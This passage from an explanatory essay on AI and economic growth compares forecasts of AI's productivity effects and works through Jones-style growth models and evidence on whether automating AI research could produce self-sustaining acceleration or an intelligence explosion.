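| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
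| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The 60% figure comes from research on the abilities each job needs, while Acemoglu's source looked at each job's tasks. The 60% is a share of tasks, not of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar. They get 40% by adding an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8%, which Acemoglu had left out because the programming task was so narrow.

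Only the change from 23% to 50% concerns the future. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, the analysis of images by AI, and reflects the technology's cost at the time. Aghion and Bunel point out that using that figure for a decade means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. They assume instead that computing costs keep falling by 22% a year. If Acemoglu's other inputs stay the same, this change raises the forecast from 0.07 to 0.14 points a year. The rest of the gap, a factor of nearly five, comes from different readings of evidence that already existed in 2024.

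Aghion and Bunel's estimates of how much AI could raise growth range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. As a check, they also compared AI with earlier technologies. Growth would rise by 1.3 points a year if AI matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 if it matched that of the digital boom in the United States around 2000.

Later estimates also vary widely. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), the AI company Anthropic used records of how people work with its model Claude and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year from the same framework. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, sets out three scenarios to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that the share of tasks done with AI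 by 2030 is 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* converts the results to TFP gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year.

### What a ten-year forecast can hold fixed

Acemoglu's calculation holds fixed what AI can do and what it costs, the list of tasks in the economy, how spending is divided among those tasks, and the pace of research.

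One advantage of the formula is that anyone who expects a bigger gain has to say which input should be bigger. He left out improvements to tasks that machines already do because generative AI mostly affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He accepted that AI would create new tasks, but expected some of them to be harmful, such as designing systems to manipulate people online. He also thought AI was unlikely to transform science enough within ten years to affect the forecast.

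The assumption of fixed spending shares matters least. When a task gets cheaper, the share of income that people spend on it changes, so Hulten's theorem is exact only for tiny improvements. Korinek and colleagues let the shares change in their full model, which gives a TFP gain of 13.4% by 2030 in the extreme scenario, compared with 14.4% from simple multiplication with fixed shares. The results are almost the same in the other two scenarios, so a forecaster can reasonably hold the shares fixed.

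The assumption about AI itself has held up worst. The experiments behind the 27% used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and METR's time horizons have grown many times longer since then. The economists Jones and Tonetti point to another gap. If a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs the same as a worker, the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

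As a rough calculation, suppose AI takes over tasks that make up 1% of spending, and the cost of using AI for them then falls by 20% a year. The gain in the first year is 0.2%, about three times Acemoglu's annual figure for all of AI. If people spend a smaller share of their income on these tasks as they get cheaper, at the rate Korinek and colleagues assume, the yearly gain shrinks, but the total after ten years is still about 1.3%, twice Acemoglu's ten-year figure.

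Actual growth hasn't yet proved Acemoglu wrong. Korinek and colleagues note that AI's effects on the labour market have been fairly muted even though use has grown quickly, which fits either a modest outcome or the early part of an extreme one. Aghion and Bunel point out that factories took about thirty years to benefit from electricity, because owners first had to reorganise them around small motors. Updating a forecast's assumptions about AI's abilities wouldn't settle the disagreement either. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI will improve.

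The fixed list of tasks is harder to judge. Nobody could have put a value on programming before there were computers, and a forecaster who wants to include new tasks has to guess how quickly AI will create them. *Contra acemoglu on ai* argues that Acemoglu dismissed new tasks and improvements to existing machines without good evidence, although such improvements drove much past growth. One of its examples is an algorithm that gives better search results with the same amount of computing. Leaving out new tasks and improved machines probably makes the forecast too low, and changing the inputs can't correct this because the formula has no term for either. Over two or three years the error is likely to be small, since most people will still be doing tasks that are on the list.

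The same critique objects that Acemoglu covers AI's effect on research in a single sentence. Aghion and Bunel also leave this effect out of their estimate, and say the estimate may therefore be a lower bound. They expect the gains from automating ordinary production to stop once every firm has adopted AI, whereas faster discovery could raise growth permanently.

Korinek and colleagues did include research, and in their model it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Physical work, such as running experiments, still limits the pace, and new ideas take years to accumulate. Acemoglu's assumption about research therefore looks reasonable up to 2030. But his forecast runs to about 2034, and Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound because their model omits some of the ways in which research and automation speed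 each other up.

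## Growth models in which technology helps to produce technology

Acemoglu and most of the forecasters who disagreed with him took the pace of research as given. Growth economists have models that explain this pace, and several groups now use them to work out what would happen if AI did the research. In these models, whether progress would speed up, hold steady or fade depends mainly on two exponents in one equation.

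### From Solow to Jones

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Solow showed why an economy can't grow forever just by accumulating machines. A second machine helps a worker less than the first did, and old machines wear out, so eventually all of the economy's savings go toward replacing them. Lasting growth in output per worker has to come from better technology. In Solow's model, technology improves at a constant rate set outside the model, so a forecaster can't use it to find out how AI would change that rate.

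In 1990, Paul Romer put research inside the model. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so a discovery by a few researchers can raise everybody's output. In Romer's model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers:

growth rate of technology = α × number of researchers

Here α is the productivity of one researcher, which stays constant. If a country's technology grows by 2% a year and it permanently hires 10% more researchers, its technology grows by 2.2% a year from then on.

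Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that this did not fit American history. The country had hired many more researchers over the decades, but the growth rate had stayed roughly the same. Jones kept research in the model and allowed ideas to get harder to find:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and L is the amount of research labour. The equation omits a constant that only sets the units. The exponent λ, which Jones takes to be at most one, allows for researchers getting in each other's way, for example when two teams make the same discovery. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

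The exponent on A combines two effects. Good technology helps researchers, who can use earlier results and better instruments, but the easy discoveries tend to come first. If β is zero, a technology that is twice as advanced improves by twice as much each year, so its percentage growth doesn't slow down, as in Romer's model. If β is one, it improves by the same absolute amount however advanced it is. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

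growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

With β at 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to 71% of what it was. To keep growth steady, the number of researchers has to rise just fast enough to cancel this, which happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. If r is 2 and the number of researchers grows by 5% a year, the technology improves by about 10% a year.

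### How much harder ideas get

The main evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares progress with research effort in various industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry has kept up this pace for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

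In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divide total US research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers, which has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Over the same period, research productivity, the growth that each researcher produces, has fallen 41-fold. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two of this fall, and the rise in research effort accounts for the rest. At the average rate of decline, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

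Research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, by 6.8% a year against 5.3%. But it has fallen much less for chips relative to technological progress. This relative decline is measured by β, the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1% of progress. Chip density grew by about 35% a year, which makes β about 0.2. In the economy as a whole, total factor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year, which makes β more than 3. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry rapidly increased its research.

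| Field | Period | β | r, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The crops have two values because Bloom and colleagues did each calculation in two ways. For cotton, one calculation gave a negative β, meaning that research became more productive.

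An OECD essay objects to measuring progress in percentages. From 1980 to 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year. As yields rose from about 100 bushels towards 150, the same gain shrank from 1.5% a year to about 1%. If progress is measured in bushels, ideas did not become harder to find. This is the case where β is one in Jones's equation. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentages are more useful for studying feedback, because doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run.

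Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that Bloom and colleagues could estimate the ratio λ/β but not the size of either exponent. The values of β in the table assume that λ is one. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, λ and β are both smaller, and r stays the same.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Thirty years before Jones's paper, the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines would one day take over their own improvement. The argument in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, has four steps:

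1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His premises do imply that the machine could design a better successor, but the explosion needs another premise. The successor might be only slightly better, and its own successor might be a still smaller improvement.

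In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the missing premise and called it the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers notes that it could fail if, for example, a 10% increase in intelligence led to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above the starting point. If every generation were instead 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th would be over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. Good's conclusion would therefore matter even if the thesis held for only a few dozen generations.

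The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad gives evidence against the thesis. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponentially better hardware brought only linear gains in performance.

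How much this counts against Good depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that players usually measure chess strength in Elo points, which are a logarithm of the odds of winning. If a program gains the same number of points every year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a logarithm of that measure. Because intelligence has no agreed unit, many recent models instead track the amount of research work that AI can do, which can be counted.

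### Letting AI do the research

The efficiency of AI is easier to define than its intelligence. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If a laboratory finds a way to run the same AI researcher on half the computing power, its efficiency has doubled, and the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. When AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is therefore

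L = C × A

where C is the computing power the laboratory gives to research and A is efficiency. Substituting this into Jones's equation for the growth rate gives

growth rate of A = (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many AI researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the next improvement is harder to find. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above one, the first effect wins and growth speeds up without any help from outside. This is self-sustaining acceleration. If r is exactly one, growth is steady, and if r is below one, it slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which exceeds one in exactly the same cases.)

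Good's argument therefore leaves out the size of r. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Even if AI can do all AI research, progress may slow because ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short.

Suppose β is 0.5, computing power stays fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes one year. If r is 1.5, λ is 0.75, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, times as long as the one before. The doublings take 1 year, then 0.84, 0.71, 0.59 and so on. This infinite series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.84), or about 6.3 years, at which point efficiency becomes infinite in the model. If r is 1, every doubling takes one year. If r is 0.7, λ is 0.35, and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the one before.

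| Years since the start | Doublings, r = 1.5 | Doublings, r = 1 | Doublings, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 17.8 | 6 | 4.9 |

The value of r alone doesn't determine how soon an acceleration happens. With r at 1.5 and the same first year, the series ends after about 15 years if β is 0.2, and after just under five years if β is two thirds. In the first case λ is 0.3, meaning that AI researchers duplicate a lot of each other's work, while in the second λ is 1 and they duplicate none. Past data on research effort and progress don't distinguish these cases well, because they mostly determine the ratio λ/β, which is r.

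The feedback still matters when r is below one, because laboratories keep buying computers. If computing power grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of computing power. Without the loop, research labour would grow only as fast as computing power, and efficiency would grow at r times that rate. If r is 0.7 and computing power doubles every year, efficiency eventually doubles 2.3 times a year with the loop and 0.7 times a year without it. Trammell and Korinek find the same pattern for the economy as a whole. If r is a third, automating research raises long-run technology growth from a third to a half of the growth rate of the population.

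### Why past data may show the feedback late

After two years, the accelerating process in the example has completed 2.2 doublings and the steady one has completed two, which makes the accelerating technology about 16% more efficient. An ordinary error in measuring efficiency or one lucky discovery could hide that difference. The gap grows to 0.7 doublings after three years and 1.8 after four, when the accelerating series has only 2.3 years left to run.

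Updating the forecast every year, as Hendry's results on sudden shifts would suggest doing, doesn't help much. Suppose a forecaster assumes after two years that the second year's pace, 1.2 doublings, will continue. The forecast for the end of the fifth year is then about 5.8 doublings in total, but the true figure is 9.2, so the technology is about ten times as efficient as predicted. The first miss, at the end of the third year, is too small to stand out.

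The shape of the trend is even less useful if it comes from a time when people did all the research, because research labour then doesn't depend on the technology and there is no loop. A technology with an r of 1.5 and a research workforce growing by 10% a year improves by about 15% a year. So does a technology with an r of 0.7 and a workforce growing by about 21% a year. The two curves are identical, but if AI took over the research in both fields and computing power stayed fixed, progress would accelerate in the first and slow down in the second. Estimating r for AI therefore requires data on research effort as well as progress.

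Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of treating a faster trend as proof that the acceleration will sustain itself. When AI starts to take over work from people, research effort can jump, and progress speeds up for a while even if r is below one. Trammell and Korinek expect a temporary speedup like this in the wider economy as capital flows into automated research.

### What infinity in the model means

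Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes efficiency will become infinite. An infinite result is a sign that the equation is being used outside the range in which it describes the world. An exponential curve can describe a young colony of bacteria, even though it will stop fitting when the food runs out. In the same way, a model of accelerating research can fit well over many doublings and then fail. Jones's equation has no upper limit on A, although any task needs some minimum amount of computing.

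The time each pass through the feedback loop takes also limits growth. Ray Solomonoff described an early version of the problem in 1985. If computers double in speed every two years, and their designers are programs running on those computers, then the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The later doublings would have to happen within hours, but each one requires designing and building a new generation of chips, which takes a factory much longer.

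Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If it has any minimum, the technology can't become infinite by a given date, no matter how much each round improves it. In the example with r at 1.5, the sixteenth doubling would take about 27 days. If every doubling required a new round of training, and a round took at least a month, the model would stop applying at around 5.8 years, when efficiency would be about 33,000 times its starting level. Efficiency would then double twelve times a year, growing by a factor of about 4,000 annually.

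Ord also shows that growth can keep speeding up without becoming infinite at any date. If a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and its growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, it eventually passes every finite level but is never infinite. A forecaster who sees the growth rate rise therefore can't infer an explosion by a particular date, since that depends on what happens at levels of technology nobody has reached. The forecast of an explosion at a finite date comes partly from the shape of Jones's equation, in which every effect is a power of A.

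Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a program goes from one mistake in every hundred tasks to one in every thousand, and then to none, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, but the program has only reached 100% reliability. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this, because an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. An AI system with such a horizon could still be poor at learning new skills.

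### Why r can change

The values of r in the table above are based on human researchers. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why r could be higher for AI researchers. People work separately and share ideas slowly, whereas a laboratory could use extra computing power to run one larger system instead of many small ones, which might reduce duplication and raise λ. A large model might also consider combinations of ideas too big for a person to hold in mind, which might lower β. The average ability of researchers also fell as countries hired more of them, so the headcount overstates the growth in effort. A laboratory can avoid this by running many copies of its best model. Economists who corrected for the fall in ability raised the estimate of r for the economy from 1/3 to about 3/5, which is still below one.

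The chip estimate of r = 5 may be too high because it leaves out what the industry gained from research in other fields. If chipmakers benefited from advances in optics and chemistry that others paid for, their own researchers were responsible for less of the progress in chips. Automating only the work of chip researchers would then give a smaller boost than the estimate suggests.

Learning by doing, which Trammell and Korinek mention, could also lower r once AI does the research, because some improvements need information from real use. A million AI researchers can't find out how well a new product works for customers faster than they use it. The same problem arises inside a laboratory if experiments need computing power that doesn't grow with the number of AI researchers. Adding researchers then helps less and less, because computing power increasingly limits progress.

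Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't treat the exponents as constants. Progress that is accelerating now may not keep accelerating, although they consider even a temporary acceleration notable. In the example with r at 1.5, suppose ideas become harder to find after eight doublings, and β rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This happens 4.7 years in, when efficiency is 256 times its starting level. From then on r is 0.83, and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last. A forecaster who estimated r during the first four years would have predicted that efficiency would become infinite less than two years after the point where progress actually began to slow.

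Some economists doubt that the growth rate responds to r in this way. In one family of models that Trammell and Korinek review, research has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Adding researchers then raises the growth rate only up to a fixed ceiling. AI could bring an economy to that ceiling sooner, but couldn't raise growth above it unless better technology also raised the ceiling. In another family, firms stop investing in research if rivals overtake each invention too quickly for the research to be profitable, so even a huge supply of cheap researchers might not speed up progress. Both families can match the century of steady growth and rising research effort that Jones's model explains, so we can't tell from that record which of these models describes automated research.

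## How strongly AI is speeding up AI research

To find out whether automated research would speed itself up, several groups have turned to data on AI research itself. Most of them ask about software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that go into an AI system. A laboratory can put better software to work almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that progress could keep accelerating through software alone, even with a fixed stock of computer hardware. They call this a software intelligence explosion. The argument needs four premises:

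1. AI can do enough of the tasks that make up AI research.
2. Each improvement adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires.
3. Research does not run short of computing power for experiments.
4. The time it takes to train a new model does not set the pace.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for a speed-up that fits years of progress into months or less. Such a speed-up requires self-sustaining acceleration, but self-sustaining acceleration could also be too slow to qualify.

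### How much of the research AI can do

An AI that could do everything a human researcher does would give a laboratory a far larger workforce than the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models.

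So far AI does part of the work of AI research. Anthropic sorted its work on model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. According to Chan and colleagues, the weighted share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell which tasks remain.

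OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, worked 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August for every day of human labour. Before June they had worked less than the people did. A November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers how unevenly agents perform, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main estimates. In October, agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users.

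Hours of running time overstate how much research the agents do. In the September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development, even though its heaviest users run up agent bills of up to $23,000 a day.

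METR's time horizon measurements cover a longer period. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of software and research tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On the January 2026 version, which has 228 tasks, the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or every 131 days if the calculation starts in 2023. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if the still faster pace since 2024 continues, by mid-2028 models will be able to do projects that take a person several months.

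METR's time horizon measure is weakest for long tasks. Tadepalli notes that METR estimated 31 of the tasks at eight hours or more, but only five of those have times from people who completed them, and the rest are guesses by someone familiar with the task. The tasks also have a clearer scope than real work and are scored automatically, so a model with a horizon of several months could still struggle with a vague assignment.

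The usual objection to this premise is that some necessary tasks, called weak links, limit total output however well the other tasks are done. Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks almost instantly and everyone moves to the remaining 10%, which then go ten times as fast. If every task is needed in a fixed proportion, research as a whole can be at most ten times as fast.

Research needn't be that rigid, because more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Tadepalli's model gives the highest output that research can reach, compared with people working alone, as

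limit = (1 / share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily tasks can substitute for one another, from 0 for fixed proportions up to 1. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit with 90% automation is about 370 times instead of ten. The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks, so the outcome depends on whether automation advances fast enough to keep the tasks people still do from holding up the rest.

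To measure this, Tadepalli combines the time horizon with the lengths of METR's tasks. If long tasks become rarer in a regular way, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously required people. Software accounts for about 46% of the horizon's growth, and the rest comes from training with more computing power. On these figures, each doubling of cumulative research doubles the limit about 3.45 times, an 11-fold increase. Tadepalli calls this number of doublings the capability return. If it exceeds one, the weak links stop holding research back in the long run.

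The margin is uncertain because the estimate of how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The return falls to about 1.4 with the lowest value Tadepalli considers for that estimate, and also if research tasks can't replace each other at all. Under both assumptions together, it falls to about 0.5 and people remain the bottleneck.

### Whether each improvement pays for the next

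This premise depends on whether the returns to research, r, exceed one. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast an algorithm becomes more efficient with how fast research on it grows. The table gives estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) for language models and computer vision, and earlier estimates that Eth and Davidson collected for other fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
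|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 | not given |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | not given |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but the ranges are wide, partly because nobody records research effort directly. Ho and Whitfill estimate it by counting the different authors who have published in a field. Defining the field too narrowly leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields, and defining it too broadly includes people who did not contribute. The error cancels only if the number of authors counted grew at the same rate as the number of actual contributors.

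Chan and colleagues use the results to calculate how fast progress would accelerate after AI has automated all of the research. Ho and Whitfill's exponents, averaged over three areas of AI, are 1.40 for λ, the effect of more researchers, and 1.01 for β, the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1.40−1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 8.5 doublings, which would take about a year and a half if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace.

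The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else runs short. It also uses a λ of 1.40, which is high, since Jones took λ to be at most 1. With r still at 1.39, a λ of 1 lengthens the year and a half to about 23 months, and a λ of 0.75 lengthens it to about 30 months. The time could also be shorter, because the calculation starts from today's pace, and Eth and Davidson expect a large jump in speed as soon as millions of AI researchers start work.

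The estimates of r may be too high because computing power grew quickly in the years they cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments. The estimates may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or connecting it to tools. Eth and Davidson think that including these could as much as double r.

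Another difficulty is that the estimates mostly measure the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of AI systems a laboratory can use as researchers depends on the computing power needed to run them. In at least one case, the two fell at similar rates. OpenAI found that the computing power needed for image recognition halved about every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running the model.

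Nobody expects r to stay above one forever, since any fixed set of computers has a limit to what it can do. Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is far away. By their rough estimate, a human brain does about 10^24 calculations between birth and adulthood, and by early 2025 the largest AI training runs already used close to 10^26. If AI needs a hundred times as much computing as a person to learn the same things, its efficiency can double almost seven times before it matches the brain. That is fewer than the 8.5 doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation, so a tenfold speed-up would need either a larger gap when automation arrives, which Eth and Davidson expect, or AI that learns more efficiently than people.

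### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold while computing power stayed the same, most of the new researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

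Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution. They estimated it from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as the relative prices changed. If the elasticity is above one, extra researchers can make up for a lack of computers, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below one, the scarce input limits total research output. They got 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used for research, and −0.10 when they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The second estimate is zero within the margin of error, which means that extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all.

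These results differ because they make different assumptions about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, better algorithms don't allow more experiments. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many experiments of the old size, but if it also trains models twice as large, a full-scale experiment takes as much compute as before, and the laboratory can run no more of them.

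Eth and Davidson reply that the results of small experiments can predict those of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large AI workforce could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop a failing one early, and shift to work that needs little computing, such as better prompts and tools.

The best evidence against this reply is that many past improvements work only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language model designs with and without individual innovations, and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run multiplied efficiency by 2,700, and the rest multiplied it by only about 2.6.

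Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case. Suppose an AI system's capability is the computing power used to train it multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of the computing power. A laboratory with 100 units of computing power doubles its model's capability by raising efficiency from 50 to 100, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the laboratory buys more computers. In this case, capability would stall even if research were perfectly automated, although past data would show rapid progress in algorithms.

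Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was about 1 to 4 before they accounted for fixed hardware, and 0.5 to 2 afterwards. In March 2025, they estimated a 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion if AI could do all AI research, hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened to prevent it.

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. AI research also allows quick checks, since an agent can change an algorithm and measure whether it runs faster.

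### Training time

The largest training runs can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new run, a million researchers would still produce only about four generations of models a year.

Laboratories can shorten training runs by using some of their efficiency gains for speed. In Eth and Davidson's example, a laboratory that becomes 30 times as efficient trains a model ten times as large in a third of the time. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months, or into eight months if each takes 75% as long. But shortening the runs takes up gains that would otherwise have made the models better, so the acceleration is weaker. Davidson estimated that training would multiply the time from full automation to vastly superhuman AI by between one and three.

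This makes training time more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one, as long as runs can keep getting shorter. If they can't, laboratories would need ways to improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Fine-tuning already does this to some extent, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much improvement it can provide.

### The loop as it runs today

AI has not automated all of AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the feedback loop in its present, partial form. They multiply three elasticities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is more than one:

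return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

They set the return to research to one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Past training runs suggest that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the index.

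They have almost no evidence on how much research effort rises as AI improves, so they work out how large the effect would have to be for the feedback loop to just sustain itself. The threshold is about 15% more research effort for each additional point on the index. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency would add 0.065 points, which would raise research effort by 1% and produce another 1% gain in efficiency. One point is roughly the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

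To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. METR's trial even found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI multiplied their output by about four. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, especially since they think the engineers' figure is too high.

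Even so, the loop speeds up progress. At 9% per point, the product of the three elasticities is a little under 0.6. If it stayed there, progress would eventually be more than twice as fast as without the loop.

The conclusion is also sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If it grows tenfold a year, as one estimate has it, and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop is already strong enough. If it grows 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18%. The productivity figure is just as uncertain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

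The current effect may also be higher than the average. If AI had given engineers no help over the first eight points and then quadrupled their output over the last eight, the current effect would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Requiring two kinds of progress

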